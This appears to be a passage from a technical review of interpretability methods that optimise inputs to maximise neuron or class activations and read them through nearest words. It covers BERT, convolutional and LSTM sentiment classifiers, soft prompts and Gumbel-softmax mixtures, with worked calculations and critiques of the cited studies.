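The word vectors in this comparison are too long to come from the raw embedding matrix. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, measured that matrix for the same model and found a mean length of 1.40, not 16.9, and a mean cosine of 0.44 between pairs of tokens. The standard BERT code normalises the sum of the three vectors, which would explain both the larger numbers and why a search with no length limit ended with vectors only slightly longer than those of words.

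### How close is a cosine of 0.124?

Baeumel and colleagues illustrate the scale with the word *sofa*, which has a cosine of 0.67 with *couch*, 0.33 with *pillows* and 0.15 with *unit*. Only about 100 of the 30,000 words in the vocabulary have a cosine above 0.3 with *sofa*, and roughly half fall between 0.1 and 0.2. An optimised vector is thus about as close to its closest word as *sofa* is to a random word.

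It also helps to compare an optimised vector with a random direction, because even a meaningless vector has a closest word. Suppose the $N$ words are spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions, and let $z$ be a random vector of length 1. The squares of its $d$ coordinates sum to 1, so each averages $1/d$. By symmetry, the cosine of $z$ with any given word has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. With $d = 768$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, and in so many dimensions the distribution is close to normal.

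The closest word has the highest of $N$ such cosines. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A common approximation is $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which gives 4.54 for $N = 30{,}522$ but is somewhat too high. The actual value is about 4.12, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \cos(z, e_j)\Big] \approx \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{d}} \approx \frac{4.12}{27.7} \approx 0.15.$$

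Individual random directions differ from this by about 0.01. *LLaCO* (2026) uses the same reasoning to study how noise affects token vectors, and gives $m_N \approx 4.44$ for 130,067 tokens. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) covers the related problem of the smallest and largest angles among many random vectors.

The average of 0.124 is below what a random direction would reach in an evenly spread vocabulary, and the last layer's 0.159 is only just above it. This benchmark depends heavily on vocabulary size and the number of dimensions. It is about 0.23 for 20,000 words in 300 dimensions and 0.07 for 130,067 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so the 0.24 that Poerner and colleagues found in an earlier model can't be compared directly with BERT's 0.124.

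The words closest to an optimised vector also tend to be almost equally close. For one first-layer neuron they were *fuscous*, *sicilian* and *snails*, and for another *swollen*, *triassic* and *skate*, all six at 0.12. The same model of random directions predicts an average gap of only 0.008 between the closest word and the next. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that when distances are this similar, a little noise is likely to change which point is nearest.

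One neuron in the last layer looks more promising. The words closest to its optimised vector were *contradictory* (0.19), *cerambycidae* (a family of beetles, 0.17) and *conflicting* (0.16). Fewer than one random direction in 500 would reach 0.19 if words were evenly spread. The agreement between *contradictory* and *conflicting* is weaker evidence than it seems, because words with similar embeddings tend to be close to the same vectors.

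Real vocabularies are not evenly spread, and this changes the benchmark. Suppose that all word vectors, scaled to length 1, share a direction $c$:

$$u_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_j,$$

where the $v_j$ are at right angles to $c$ and evenly spread. The mean cosine between two words is then about $\rho$. A random vector is as likely to point away from $c$ as towards it, so this component cancels on average, and the expected maximum falls to about $0.15\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With Luisto's 0.44 for the raw matrix, this is 0.11. With $\rho = 0.15$, which fits the *sofa* example better, it is 0.14. Clusters of related words lower it further, because they act as fewer independent draws.

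Gradient ascent on word weights favours the directions in which the vocabulary varies most, which should bring the optimised vectors closer to words than random directions are. A reasonable benchmark is therefore between 0.11 and 0.15, and on this measure the average optimised vector is about as close to a word as a meaningless vector would be. Running random vectors through the same comparison would measure the benchmark directly, with very little work.

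### Why most vectors are far from every word

A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more words than any vocabulary contains. *LLaCO* compared 4,096 tokens with the rest of the vocabulary in each of eight recent language models. Depending on the model, 94.8% to 99.9% of the pairs had cosines between −0.1 and 0.1. The average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 in Qwen3-8B to 0.49 in Moonlight-16B.

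Many of these close neighbours are the same word in another form. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) looked up the five nearest neighbours of words such as *run* and *nation* in six models, and about two thirds of them differed from the original word only in capitalisation, spacing or punctuation.

Each word is the closest match for a huge region of embedding space that is otherwise empty. *LLaCO* calculates that, with 130,067 competing tokens in 4,096 dimensions, random noise must be about 14 times as long as a token's vector before another token becomes the better match half the time. The cosine between the noisy vector and the original token is then only about 0.07. The nearest word can therefore be correct even when the vector hardly resembles it, but a nearest-word search also returns a word when the vector is unrelated to any word.

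Real words also leave most of the available directions unused. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe the arrangement of neighbouring tokens. For the Pythia models, once he removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates were between 9.5 and 17 at every size, even though the largest model's embeddings have 5,120 dimensions. His method increasingly underestimates above about 15 dimensions, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Gradient ascent can move in all 5,120 dimensions, so it is unlikely to stay near the real tokens.

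Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if it favours some directions over others. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found this in every set of word vectors it tested. The Google News vectors that Kim used have an average length of 2.04, and their mean has length 0.69. If the vectors were evenly spread, the mean would be close to zero. Much of the remaining variation was confined to about ten of the 300 dimensions, and the strongest of these encoded how often a word occurs. Removing the mean and a few of the strongest directions improved text classifiers in 34 of 40 comparisons, so classifiers don't seem to need much of the information in them.

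The strength of the shared direction varies between models. Among 13 older transformers, Luisto found mean cosines from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. The larger models in *Kronecker Embeddings* have much lower values than BERT (0.01 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.02 for Qwen3-32B), but the small SmolLM2-135M has 0.45. The estimate for random directions should therefore be more accurate for many newer models than for BERT.

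*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) summarises an explanation by Gao and colleagues, who trace the effect to rare and unused tokens. A token that never occurs is always a wrong answer when the model predicts words, so training only pushes its vector away from the model's predictions. The vectors of many such tokens can end up moving in the same direction. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports a direction in GPT-2 that tracks word frequency, and removing it made the output embeddings more evenly spread. The 2024 paper argues that self-attention also produces anisotropy, but this argument applies more to the vectors inside the network than to the embedding matrix.

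Word embeddings share a common direction, which raises or lowers an optimised vector's cosine with nearly every word. A cosine of 0.15 may therefore reflect only this shared component. *Kronecker Embeddings* subtracts the mean embedding before looking for neighbours, and the same precaution makes sense for optimised vectors.

**Frequency and length.** In BERT, common words have shorter vectors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, grouped the vocabulary by how often each word occurs in Wikipedia:

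| Frequency rank | Mean length | Mean distance to the 3 nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100–500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500–5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

Rare words are farther from the origin and from one another than common words are. Li and colleagues describe the gaps between rare words as "holes" in which meaning may be poorly defined. An optimised vector in such a hole may be closest in direction to a rare word but closest in distance to a common one.

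To see this, take an optimised vector of length 1.4. A rare word of length 1.45 at a cosine of 0.12 is at a distance of

$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.45^2 - 2 \times 1.4 \times 1.45 \times 0.12} \approx 1.89.$$

A common word of length 0.95 at right angles to the optimised vector is only 1.69 away from it. The common word is therefore the nearest by ordinary distance, although its direction is unrelated to the optimised vector's.

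The relationship between a token's frequency and the length of its vector varies across models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that frequency has a weaker effect on the embeddings of the newer EuroBERT-610m. Frequent tokens have shorter vectors in BERT, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but longer ones in seven of the embedding matrices that Quemy studied. A researcher who uses distance should check which tokens have short vectors in the model being studied.

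A few vectors can be the nearest neighbours of very many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for detecting this problem, calls them hubs. It uses the term "antihubs" for vectors that are never a near neighbour of any other. Both become more common as the number of dimensions grows.

Quemy found hubs made of short vectors in the embedding matrices of several current models, and the reason is geometric. Two vectors of length $\rho$ at right angles are $\rho\sqrt{2}$ apart, but a vector close to the origin is only about $\rho$ from either of them, so it is nearer to both than they are to each other. This is true whatever its token means, and some of the shortest vectors belong to padding or other tokens that the model never trained on.

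Using cosine instead of distance removed the effect on Quemy's dimension estimates in every model except GLM-4.7, which has 485 near-zero vectors that all point the same way. Once scaled to the same length, these vectors nearly coincide and can fill a list of nearest neighbours. A list of nearest words full of padding or odd symbols may therefore reflect the embedding matrix rather than the target unit.

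### Recovering a word from a group of neurons

In their second experiment, Baeumel and colleagues tested how many neurons it takes before the optimised vector resembles a word. They chose 100 target words, 80 at random and 20 by hand to include common ones. For each word, they recorded the activation of every neuron and selected the $k$ neurons that responded most. They then maximised the mean activation of those $k$ neurons, starting from a random input, and checked whether the target word was the closest word to the optimised vector.

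The "absolute" method of selecting neurons picks those with the highest activations. The "relative" method first divides each activation by the highest that any vocabulary item produces in that neuron, so that neurons with large values for many words do not dominate.

| Selection | $k$ | Cosine with target word | Target is closest | Target in closest 20 | Activation, optimised | Activation, target word |
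|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | 10 | 0.015 | 1% | 3% | 13.27 | 1.68 |
| absolute | 100 | 0.140 | 22% | 32% | 3.32 | 1.07 |
| absolute | 250 | 0.198 | 36% | 59% | 2.01 | 0.88 |
| absolute | 450 | 0.263 | 53% | 66% | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| relative | 10 | 0.008 | 0% | 2% | 8.94 | 1.07 |
| relative | 100 | 0.085 | 48% | 63% | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| relative | 250 | 0.207 | 67% | 75% | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| relative | 450 | 0.266 | 65% | 68% | 1.16 | 0.69 |

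With 250 neurons and relative selection, the target was the closest word in 67% of cases, compared with one in 30,522 by chance. With 10 neurons, the method almost always failed. In two of the successful cases, the target scored well above the next word, whereas the gap for single neurons was at most 0.02. The closest words for *crowd* were *crowd* (0.38), *crowds* (0.23) and *audience* (0.23), and those for *hilltop* were *hilltop* (0.28) and *rooftop* (0.20).

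A higher cosine with the target does not always mean a better match. At 100 neurons, absolute selection gave a higher mean cosine than the other selection method (0.140 against 0.085) but identified the target less than half as often. This is probably because the absolute groups for different words share many neurons, so the optimised vector moves towards words in general and its cosine rises with all of them.

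Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. Their experiment can't establish this, because they chose the neurons based on how those neurons responded to the word the search was supposed to find. They acknowledge the selection may seem circular, and say it is meant to test whether the method produces word-like inputs when it should.

A calculation with neurons that encode nothing in particular shows how much the selection alone can achieve. Suppose there are 9,216 linear neurons, as many as BERT has in its 12 layers of 768, each with random weights. Choose the $k$ neurons that respond most to a word with embedding $e$. Their mean activation is highest in the direction of their average weight vector. Each chosen neuron has a large weight along $e$, because that is why it was chosen, and random weights in the other $d-1$ directions, which mostly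 cancel when averaged. If the weights along $e$ average $s$ standard deviations, the cosine of the optimum with $e$ is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + (d-1)/k}}.$$

For $k = 250$, $s$ is about 2.3 and the cosine is 0.80. Even for $k = 10$, the cosine is 0.36, far above the 0.15 that an unrelated word might reach by chance. The search would therefore recover nearly every target word from neurons with random weights, a better result than it achieved in BERT. A 67% success rate is good evidence that gradient ascent and projection to words work together as intended, but it is weak evidence about how BERT stores words.

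In the failed runs with 10 neurons, the target word was a good input for the group, but the search found inputs that excited it about eight times as strongly. These failures therefore don't show that small groups cannot encode words, although Baeumel and colleagues draw that conclusion. With 450 neurons and relative selection, the optimised input excited the group only 1.7 times as strongly as the word did, which suggests that it is harder to excite many neurons at once with an input unlike any word.

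Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that where the search missed the target word at 250 neurons, those neurons did not encode it. If every success is taken to show that the neurons encode the word, and every failure that they do not, no result could count against the method. Independent evidence would be needed. For example, one could choose the neurons using one set of sentences and test whether they respond to the same word in others.

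## Reading optimised vectors through their nearest words

Projection to words replaces an optimised vector $e^*$ with the vocabulary item whose embedding is closest to it, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\text{word}(e^*) = \underset{j}{\arg\max}\; \cos(e^*, m_j),$$

where $m_j$ is row $j$ of the embedding matrix. In practice, researchers list the five or ten closest words and look for a common theme.

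The list of nearest words describes the target unit only if words with similar embeddings also have similar effects on that unit. Embeddings mostly reflect the contexts in which words appear, so this assumption about the classifier needs checking. Two studies relied on it to interpret trained classifiers, one convolutional and one recurrent.

### Convolutional classifiers for film reviews and news

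Yuan and colleagues interpreted two classifiers built on 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. One labels single-sentence film reviews as positive or negative, with 79.96% accuracy on test sentences. The other sorts news articles from the AG's News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, with 92.05% accuracy. The networks have three and four convolutional layers, respectively, but the published interpretations all concern the first layer.

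The method starts from a test sentence and targets the three positions that contribute most to the prediction, measured by the product of each position's activations and the gradient of the class score. The gradient alone measures only how sensitive the score is to a small change at a position, while the product also accounts for how active the position is. Yuan and colleagues add that the gradient is the same for every sentence once training is over. That can't be right for a network with max-pooling, because a position's gradient is zero in any sentence where it supplies no maximum.

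Each of the three positions has its own search. Let $a$ be the activations that the sentence produced at the chosen position, and $a'$ those that the optimised input produces there. The search adjusts the five vectors $e_1, \dots, e_5$ in the position's window to maximise

$$a \cdot a' - \lambda_1 \|E\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sim}(E), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(E) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i,j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

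The second term limits the vectors' length. The third rewards the five vectors for pointing the same way, with $\lambda_2 = 0.02$ for film reviews and 0.01 for news. Yuan and colleagues then average the five vectors and list the words closest to the average. They added the third term because very different vectors would have no meaningful average.

Since the target is in the first layer, we can work out roughly where the search ends. Let $w_{k,i}$ be the weights of filter $k$ for position $i$ of the window. As long as the filters that responded to the sentence also respond to the optimised input, $a \cdot a'$ is linear in the vectors, and its gradient for position $i$ is

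$$g_i = \sum_k a_k\, w_{k,i}.$$

Without the similarity term, the optimum is $g_i/2\lambda_1$, and the average of the five vectors points in the direction of $\sum_k a_k \sum_i w_{k,i}$. One could compute this direction from the filters without a search. The inner sum does not depend on the order of a filter's five weight vectors, so averaging discards everything the filters encode about word order.

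The same approximation shows how much the similarity term matters. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 when the five vectors are at right angles and 5 when they all point the same way, so with film reviews the term can add at most $0.02 \times 4 = 0.08$ to the objective. Suppose the five gradients are at right angles and all have length $G$. Forcing the vectors into a single direction lowers the rest of the objective by $4G^2/4\lambda_1 = 250G^2$, which is less than 0.08 only if $G$ is below about 0.018. $G$ is probably much larger, because it combines the weights of every active filter among 128. The averaging would then do far more than the similarity term to give the window a single theme.

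One of the film reviews praises *Spirit: Stallion of the Cimarron* as a "good old fashioned adventure for kids". The neighbours for this review included *unflinching*, *ok*, *smartly* and *gritty*, most of which Yuan and colleagues count as positive, although *ok* is faint praise. The other review was "Plays like one of those conversations that comic book guy on the simpsons has", which the classifier correctly labelled negative. Its plot shows 22 neighbours for the three positions. About ten are clearly negative, such as *unwatchable*, *brainless*, *miserable* and *distressingly*. Most of the others, including *ship*, *painted*, *chosen* and *jonah*, have no obvious sentiment.

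This second result is the best evidence for the method. The review contains no openly negative word, so the neighbours cannot simply be synonyms of its words. They suggest that the filters active at these positions also respond to ordinary negative words.

For a news item about an American football player, the neighbours included *Olympics*, *TOURNAMENT*, *Toulouse*, *Newcastle* and the surnames *Elarton* and *Fahrenhorst*. An item about one of Jupiter's moons produced *Solar*, *Universe*, *infrared*, *datacentre* and *protorosaur*, but also *Arrogance* and *Battens*. Yuan and colleagues concede that the names in the first list occur outside sport, but argue that they point to Sports when the only alternatives are World, Business and Sci/Tech. The interpretation therefore depends on knowing the list of classes. Without that list, a reader who saw *Toulouse* and *Newcastle* might think of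 geography, and both cities could also appear in World news.

### What the matching rates measure

Yuan and colleagues also tested the neighbours numerically. For each sentence, they took the five closest words for each of the three positions and ran all 15 words through the same classifier. The predicted class matched the prediction for the original sentence 93.4% of the time for film reviews and 84.3% of the time for news.

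Guessing would give agreement of about 0.5 with two classes and 0.25 with four. If we rescale the rates so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, they become 0.87 and 0.79. The number of classes therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the datasets. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the news items being longer, so that three positions represent less of each one.

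A high rate is possible even if many individual neighbours are wrong. If each of the 15 words independently had the right polarity with probability 0.7, and the classifier went with the majority, it would choose the right class 95% of the time. A rate of 0.934 needs a probability slightly below 0.7, so about three words in ten would have the wrong polarity. Neighbours of the same vector tend to share their errors, so the probability needed is probably higher. Even so, the rate describes the 15 words as a group, although a reader interprets them one by one.

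The target also contains information about the class before the search begins, because it consists of the sentence's own activations at the positions that contributed most to the prediction. Yuan and colleagues report no baseline that would separate this information from the effect of the search. The simplest would be to classify the three original windows, which also total 15 words if they don't overlap. Another would average the five word vectors in each window and list the neighbours of that average, without optimisation. If this also agreed with the original prediction about 93% of the time, the matching rate would not be evidence in favour of gradient ascent. Using the three positions with the lowest contributions would show whether the selection step matters.

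### A recurrent classifier and film ratings

The target in the second study does not come from a particular sentence. For the master's thesis *An Integrative Approach to Visualizing Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lopes (2020) trained a two-layer LSTM on 17,500 IMDB film reviews. The model classified 84.64% of 25,000 test reviews correctly. Its pre-trained word vectors have 100 numbers each. The thesis describes them as word2vec in one chapter and as GloVe, a similar method, in another.

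Lopes searched for a single vector that, as the entire input, would maximise the classifier's confidence that a review is positive. Each starting number was drawn at random between the lowest and highest values that real words have in that dimension. The search used a learning rate of 0.01 and stopped when the output changed by less than one millionth. The classifier scored the resulting vector as 98% positive.

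Many of the optimised vector's ten closest words were numerical ratings, including bad ones such as *3/10* as well as good ones. Lopes attributes this to cosine ignoring the length of vectors and to ratings being conceptually alike whether they are high or low. The second reason is more convincing. Reviewers write "I give it 3/10" and "I give it 8/10" in the same places, so training on contexts gives the two tokens similar vectors. Taking length into account would separate good ratings from bad ones only if their vectors differed in length, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

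Lopes then ran each of the 25,000 vocabulary items through the classifier on its own. The highest-scoring tokens were again ratings, and this time Lopes describes them as positive. The exhaustive search therefore showed the polarity that was unclear from the nearest words. It is also certain to find the highest-scoring word, and a modern computer can run 25,000 one-word inputs with very little work. Lopes nevertheless considers it much more computationally demanding than gradient ascent, which took fewer than 1,000 steps on average. Gradient ascent saves a meaningful amount of computation only for longer inputs, since there are 625 million possible pairs of words.

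Neither search helped to explain why the LSTM labelled a favourable review of *Toy Story 4* as negative, with 84% confidence. As Lopes notes, both searches describe the classifier's behaviour independently of any review. Lopes examined the prediction with LIME, a method that removes words from a text and estimates how much each contributed to the prediction. The most important words were *Toy*, *Story*, *4* and *numbers*. The training data didn't explain the error either, because the classifier rated most training reviews containing "Toy Story" as positive.

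In a classifier this sensitive to ratings, the *4* in the title might act like a score of 4 out of 10, an explanation Lopes does not consider. Changing the *4* to a 9 and running the review again would be a quick test, although this explanation would not account for the importance of *Toy* and *Story*.

### How opposites end up on the same list

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured how often a word's nearest neighbours have the opposite polarity in *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*. They used a lexicon of 13,915 words that people had rated from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), and found each word's ten nearest neighbours within it. On average, 24.3% of the neighbours had the opposite polarity with word2vec and 24.0% with GloVe. If the lexicon had equal numbers of positive and negative words, about half of randomly chosen neighbours would have the opposite polarity.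 Context-based vectors therefore contain information about polarity, but a list of ten neighbours will typically include two or three words of the opposite polarity.

This does not fully explain Lopes's result. For a linear unit, a word's cosine with the optimum has the same sign as the activation it produces (ignoring constants), so *3/10* could appear near the optimum only if it raised the score. For a non-linear unit, a word close to the optimum can still lower the score.

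Imagine word vectors with just two numbers, where the first represents how much a word's contexts resemble those of a rating and the second represents its polarity. Let the target unit be

$$f(e) = e_1 \tanh(10\,e_2).$$

This is a simplified version of what an LSTM can do, with one factor controlling how much to store and the other controlling the sign. If the vector's length is at most 1, the optimum is about $(0.97, 0.25)$. The tanh is already close to its maximum when $e_2$ is 0.25, so the search gains more by increasing $e_1$. Three words then compare as follows:

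| Word | Vector | Activation | Cosine with optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/10 | (0.95, 0.30) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3/10 | (0.95, −0.30) | −0.95 | 0.85 |
| lovely | (0.30, 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.66 |

*3/10* is closer to the optimum than *lovely* is, although it has the most negative activation of the three. The unit depends heavily on polarity, but a small difference in the vector is enough to determine polarity, and cosine gives that difference little weight. Lopes's LSTM may work this way, or *3/10* may raise the LSTM's positive score when it is the only input. Running that token alone through the classifier would settle the question.

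The neighbours of a word can change when a classifier adjusts its own embeddings. In Kim's classifier, *good* was the closest word to *bad* until training on film reviews separated them. The classifier had two embedding matrices, one fixed and one updated during training. Every filter applied the same weights to both and added the results. A filter's preferred direction is therefore the same in both matrices, but the words closest to it can differ. If that direction lay near the vector for *bad*, its neighbours could include *good* in the fixed matrix but *terrible* and *horrible* in the trained one.

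Kim printed neighbours for only five tokens. *The Pupil Has Become the Master* (2019) compared many more pairs of sentiment words across four datasets and found the same pattern. After training on sentiment, words of similar polarity generally had high cosines and words of opposite polarity had low ones. If a classifier has a trained embedding matrix, it makes sense to use that matrix for projection.

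*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) also separates opposites, without training a classifier, by pushing the vectors of known antonyms apart. Yu and colleagues moved each word towards neighbours with similar ratings, which reduced the share of opposite neighbours to about 14%. However, these corrections come from dictionaries and human ratings. If a researcher used a corrected matrix to interpret a classifier trained on the original one, the neighbours would partly reflect the dictionary's distinctions instead of the classifier's.

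### What a list of neighbours can and cannot convey

Neighbours are most informative about properties that also determine a word's usual contexts. Topic is the clearest example, as with the astronomy words from the news classifier. Word class is another such property. Yuan and colleagues got mostly adjectives and adverbs for film reviews and more nouns for news. The lists also reflect register, the style of a particular kind of text. Numerical ratings are typical of IMDB users' reviews, and the capitals in *TOURNAMENT* and *GLOOM* look like headlines (Yuan and colleagues did not convert words to lower case). But word2vec vectors already group words by these properties before the classifier is trained. To credit the classifier with learning them, one would have to show that an untrained network with the same vectors does not produce similar lists.

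Negation is harder to detect. In Kim's fixed matrix, the neighbours of *n't* were *os*, *ca*, *ireland* and *wo*. After training on sentiment, they were *not*, *never*, *nothing* and *neither*, so the classifier had learned to represent these words similarly. An optimised vector close to this group would show that negative words matter to the target unit, but not whether they reverse the meaning of the next word or just count as negative themselves. The list of neighbours could be the same whether the classifier treats "not bad" as praise or as doubly negative.

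Averaging vectors from different positions makes this worse. Jacovi and colleagues' filter for Yelp reviews scores phrases containing "go wrong" highly because reviewers often write "you can't go wrong". The filter counts towards the positive class, but if *wrong* dominated the average of its optimised vectors, it would appear to detect complaints. Listing the nearest words for each position separately would preserve word order, but it still wouldn't show how the words interact.

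### Transformer classifiers

Most of the later evidence from transformers concerns soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that researchers place before every input to a language model. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the model labels a training set correctly. The vectors are thus optimised for accuracy on a task rather than the activation of one unit, but they occupy the same embedding space, and researchers have tried to interpret them in the same way.

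Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be almost unrelated to the task. They trained soft prompts for the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on five classification datasets, including film-review sentiment and AG's News, while penalising each prompt's distance from the embeddings of a chosen text. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large corpus. With this penalty, accuracy on two-class sentiment fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words reproduced the chosen text almost exactly (an overlap score of 98.1 out of 100). Accuracy on news fell from 88.1% to 87.3%. One prompt classified sentiment on a five-point scale about as well as unconstrained prompts did, although its nearest words were a line of computer code.

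The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5% whether a prompt's nearest words correctly described the task or formed an irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that each word is the nearest one to a whole region of embedding space, and a deep network can respond very differently to different points in that region. The loss for sentiment was smaller in the largest GPT-2 model (0.2%) than in the smallest (1.2%).

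These prompts started from the embeddings of the chosen texts, and the penalty kept them nearby. The experiment shows that very different word sequences are compatible with the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that an unconstrained search ends near arbitrary words. A few examples suggest that the search can move towards relevant words. One sentiment prompt moved far enough for its nearest words to change from "passive sheep" to "terrible sheep", and the name *Messi* appeared in a prompt for news topics. Khashabi and colleagues still doubt that gradients alone can reveal what input a model associates with an output. They expect that a search for an input that makes a model answer "Joe Biden" would probably produce text that is neither fluent nor a description of him.

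Replacing the vectors with their nearest words usually destroys their effect as well. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, describe the words as gibberish and say that the whole gain in performance disappears. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports an exception in a model that detects objects in images, where the nearest words or image patches kept most of the improvement. When the query did not name the object, the closest image patches showed the object itself. When the query did name it, the vectors acted more like general instructions, and their neighbours no longer matched the object. An optimised input for a class output has to supply all the evidence for the class, so it is closer to the case where the query does not name the object.

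Another approach is to train a second model to describe the vectors. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using thousands of soft prompts paired with their tasks' labels. For a soft prompt trained on AG's News, the translator produced "technology, business, sports, world", followed by less relevant words such as *contracts* and *deals*. When they tested a similar translator on more varied tasks, its descriptions retained 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. The vectors therefore contain information about the task that their nearest words often don't convey. But the translator learned to name the task, which whoever trained the prompt already knows. Its training wouldn't teach it to report, for example, that a sentiment prompt relies on numerical ratings.

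## Searching over mixtures of words

Nearest-word lists and trained translators both begin with a vector that the search has already found. Another approach restricts the search itself to vectors that real words can make up. At each position, the program stores one adjustable score $x_v$ for every vocabulary item $v$ and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(x_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(x_u/\tau)}, \qquad e = \sum_v p_v\, m_v.$$

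Here $m_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The model receives $e$, and gradient ascent adjusts the scores. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring word, and a high one spreads it over the vocabulary.

The weights are positive and sum to one, so $e$ is a weighted average of word embeddings. It therefore lies in their convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the embeddings and the straight line between any two of its points. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026), which generates text with such mixtures, calls any point in this region a soft token. The search no longer needs a limit on the length of $e$, because a weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them.

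For a linear unit, the activation of a mixture is the weighted average of its words' activations, so no mixture can activate the unit more than the best single word. In the earlier three-word example, the search would end at *great*, which projection by cosine missed. The best single word is also optimal for any convex unit, meaning one whose activation on a mixture is at most the weighted average of its activations on the words, $f(e) \le \sum_v p_v f(m_v)$. A single convolutional filter followed by max-pooling is convex, but a class score usually isn't, because the last layer subtracts some filters' outputs from others.

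When the unit is not convex, the optimum can be a mixture that matches no word. Suppose $k$ words have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. An equal mixture of them has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each (0.71 for two words, 0.32 for ten and 0.12 for 65). A mixture can therefore lie well inside the region of the words and still be about as far in direction from each word in it as BERT's free vectors were from their closest words.

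### Random noise and falling temperature

Lowering the temperature during the search forces a choice of word, but it favours whichever word is leading at the time. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise so that the search also tries other words. Two groups published it independently in 2016 as a way to train networks that choose at random between discrete options: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. Poerner and colleagues applied it to word weights. If $p_v$ is the softmax weight at temperature 1, the new weights are

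$$p^{\text{gbl}}_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log p_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v),$$

where each $u_v$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The noise has this odd form because it makes word $v$ come out on top with a probability of exactly $p_v$, whatever the temperature. The temperature only determines how much weight the winner gets.

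Take the three words from before with scores of 1, 2 and 0, and suppose the random numbers are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Word | Softmax weight | Noise | Weight at $\tau = 5$ | Weight at $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.24 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 0.999 |
| great | 0.67 | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| table | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.000 |

At the high temperature, the mixture is $(0.70, 0.66)$, which isn't the vector of any of the three words. At the low temperature, it is almost exactly the vector of *superb*, $(0.5, 0.9)$. *Superb* got the largest weight by chance in this draw, and *great* would get it in about two draws in three. Since *great* activates the unit more, gradient ascent raises the score of *great* over many draws.

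Jang and colleagues explain that raising the temperature makes the gradients vary less from one draw to the next, but also makes the samples blends rather than near-single choices. They therefore start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. Maddison and colleagues warn that if the temperature is too high, the system may settle on a blend that works well but does much worse once rounded to a single option. They prove that the distribution of samples has no peak among the blends if the temperature $\tau$ is at most $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ options, which is about 0.00003 for BERT's vocabulary. They call this rule conservative and leave the best temperature to be found by experiment.

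### A caption model with a language half and a visual half

Poerner and colleagues tested the method on their copy of Imaginet, the caption model whose language half predicts the next word and whose visual half predicts features of the picture. They trained it on 566,435 captions, using 1,024-dimensional word vectors and 1,024 hidden GRU units in each half.

They compared corpus search with four kinds of gradient ascent: over free vectors, over unconstrained word weights, over softmax mixtures and over Gumbel-softmax mixtures. At each position, they took the nearest word for free vectors and the word with the largest weight for the other three. They then compared how strongly the resulting words activated each target. The targets were groups of hidden GRU units and 160 randomly chosen neurons in the projection layer, which produces the model's outputs.

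Gumbel-softmax was the only one of the four to beat corpus search, and it did so in both halves and for both kinds of target. The paired $t$ statistics ranged from 14.1 for hidden units in the visual half to 33.6 for output neurons in the language half. For output neurons in the visual half, $t$ was 23.5. That test covered at most 160 neurons, so the average gain was at least about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the gains ($23.5/\sqrt{160}$), and the advantage must have been fairly consistent across neurons.

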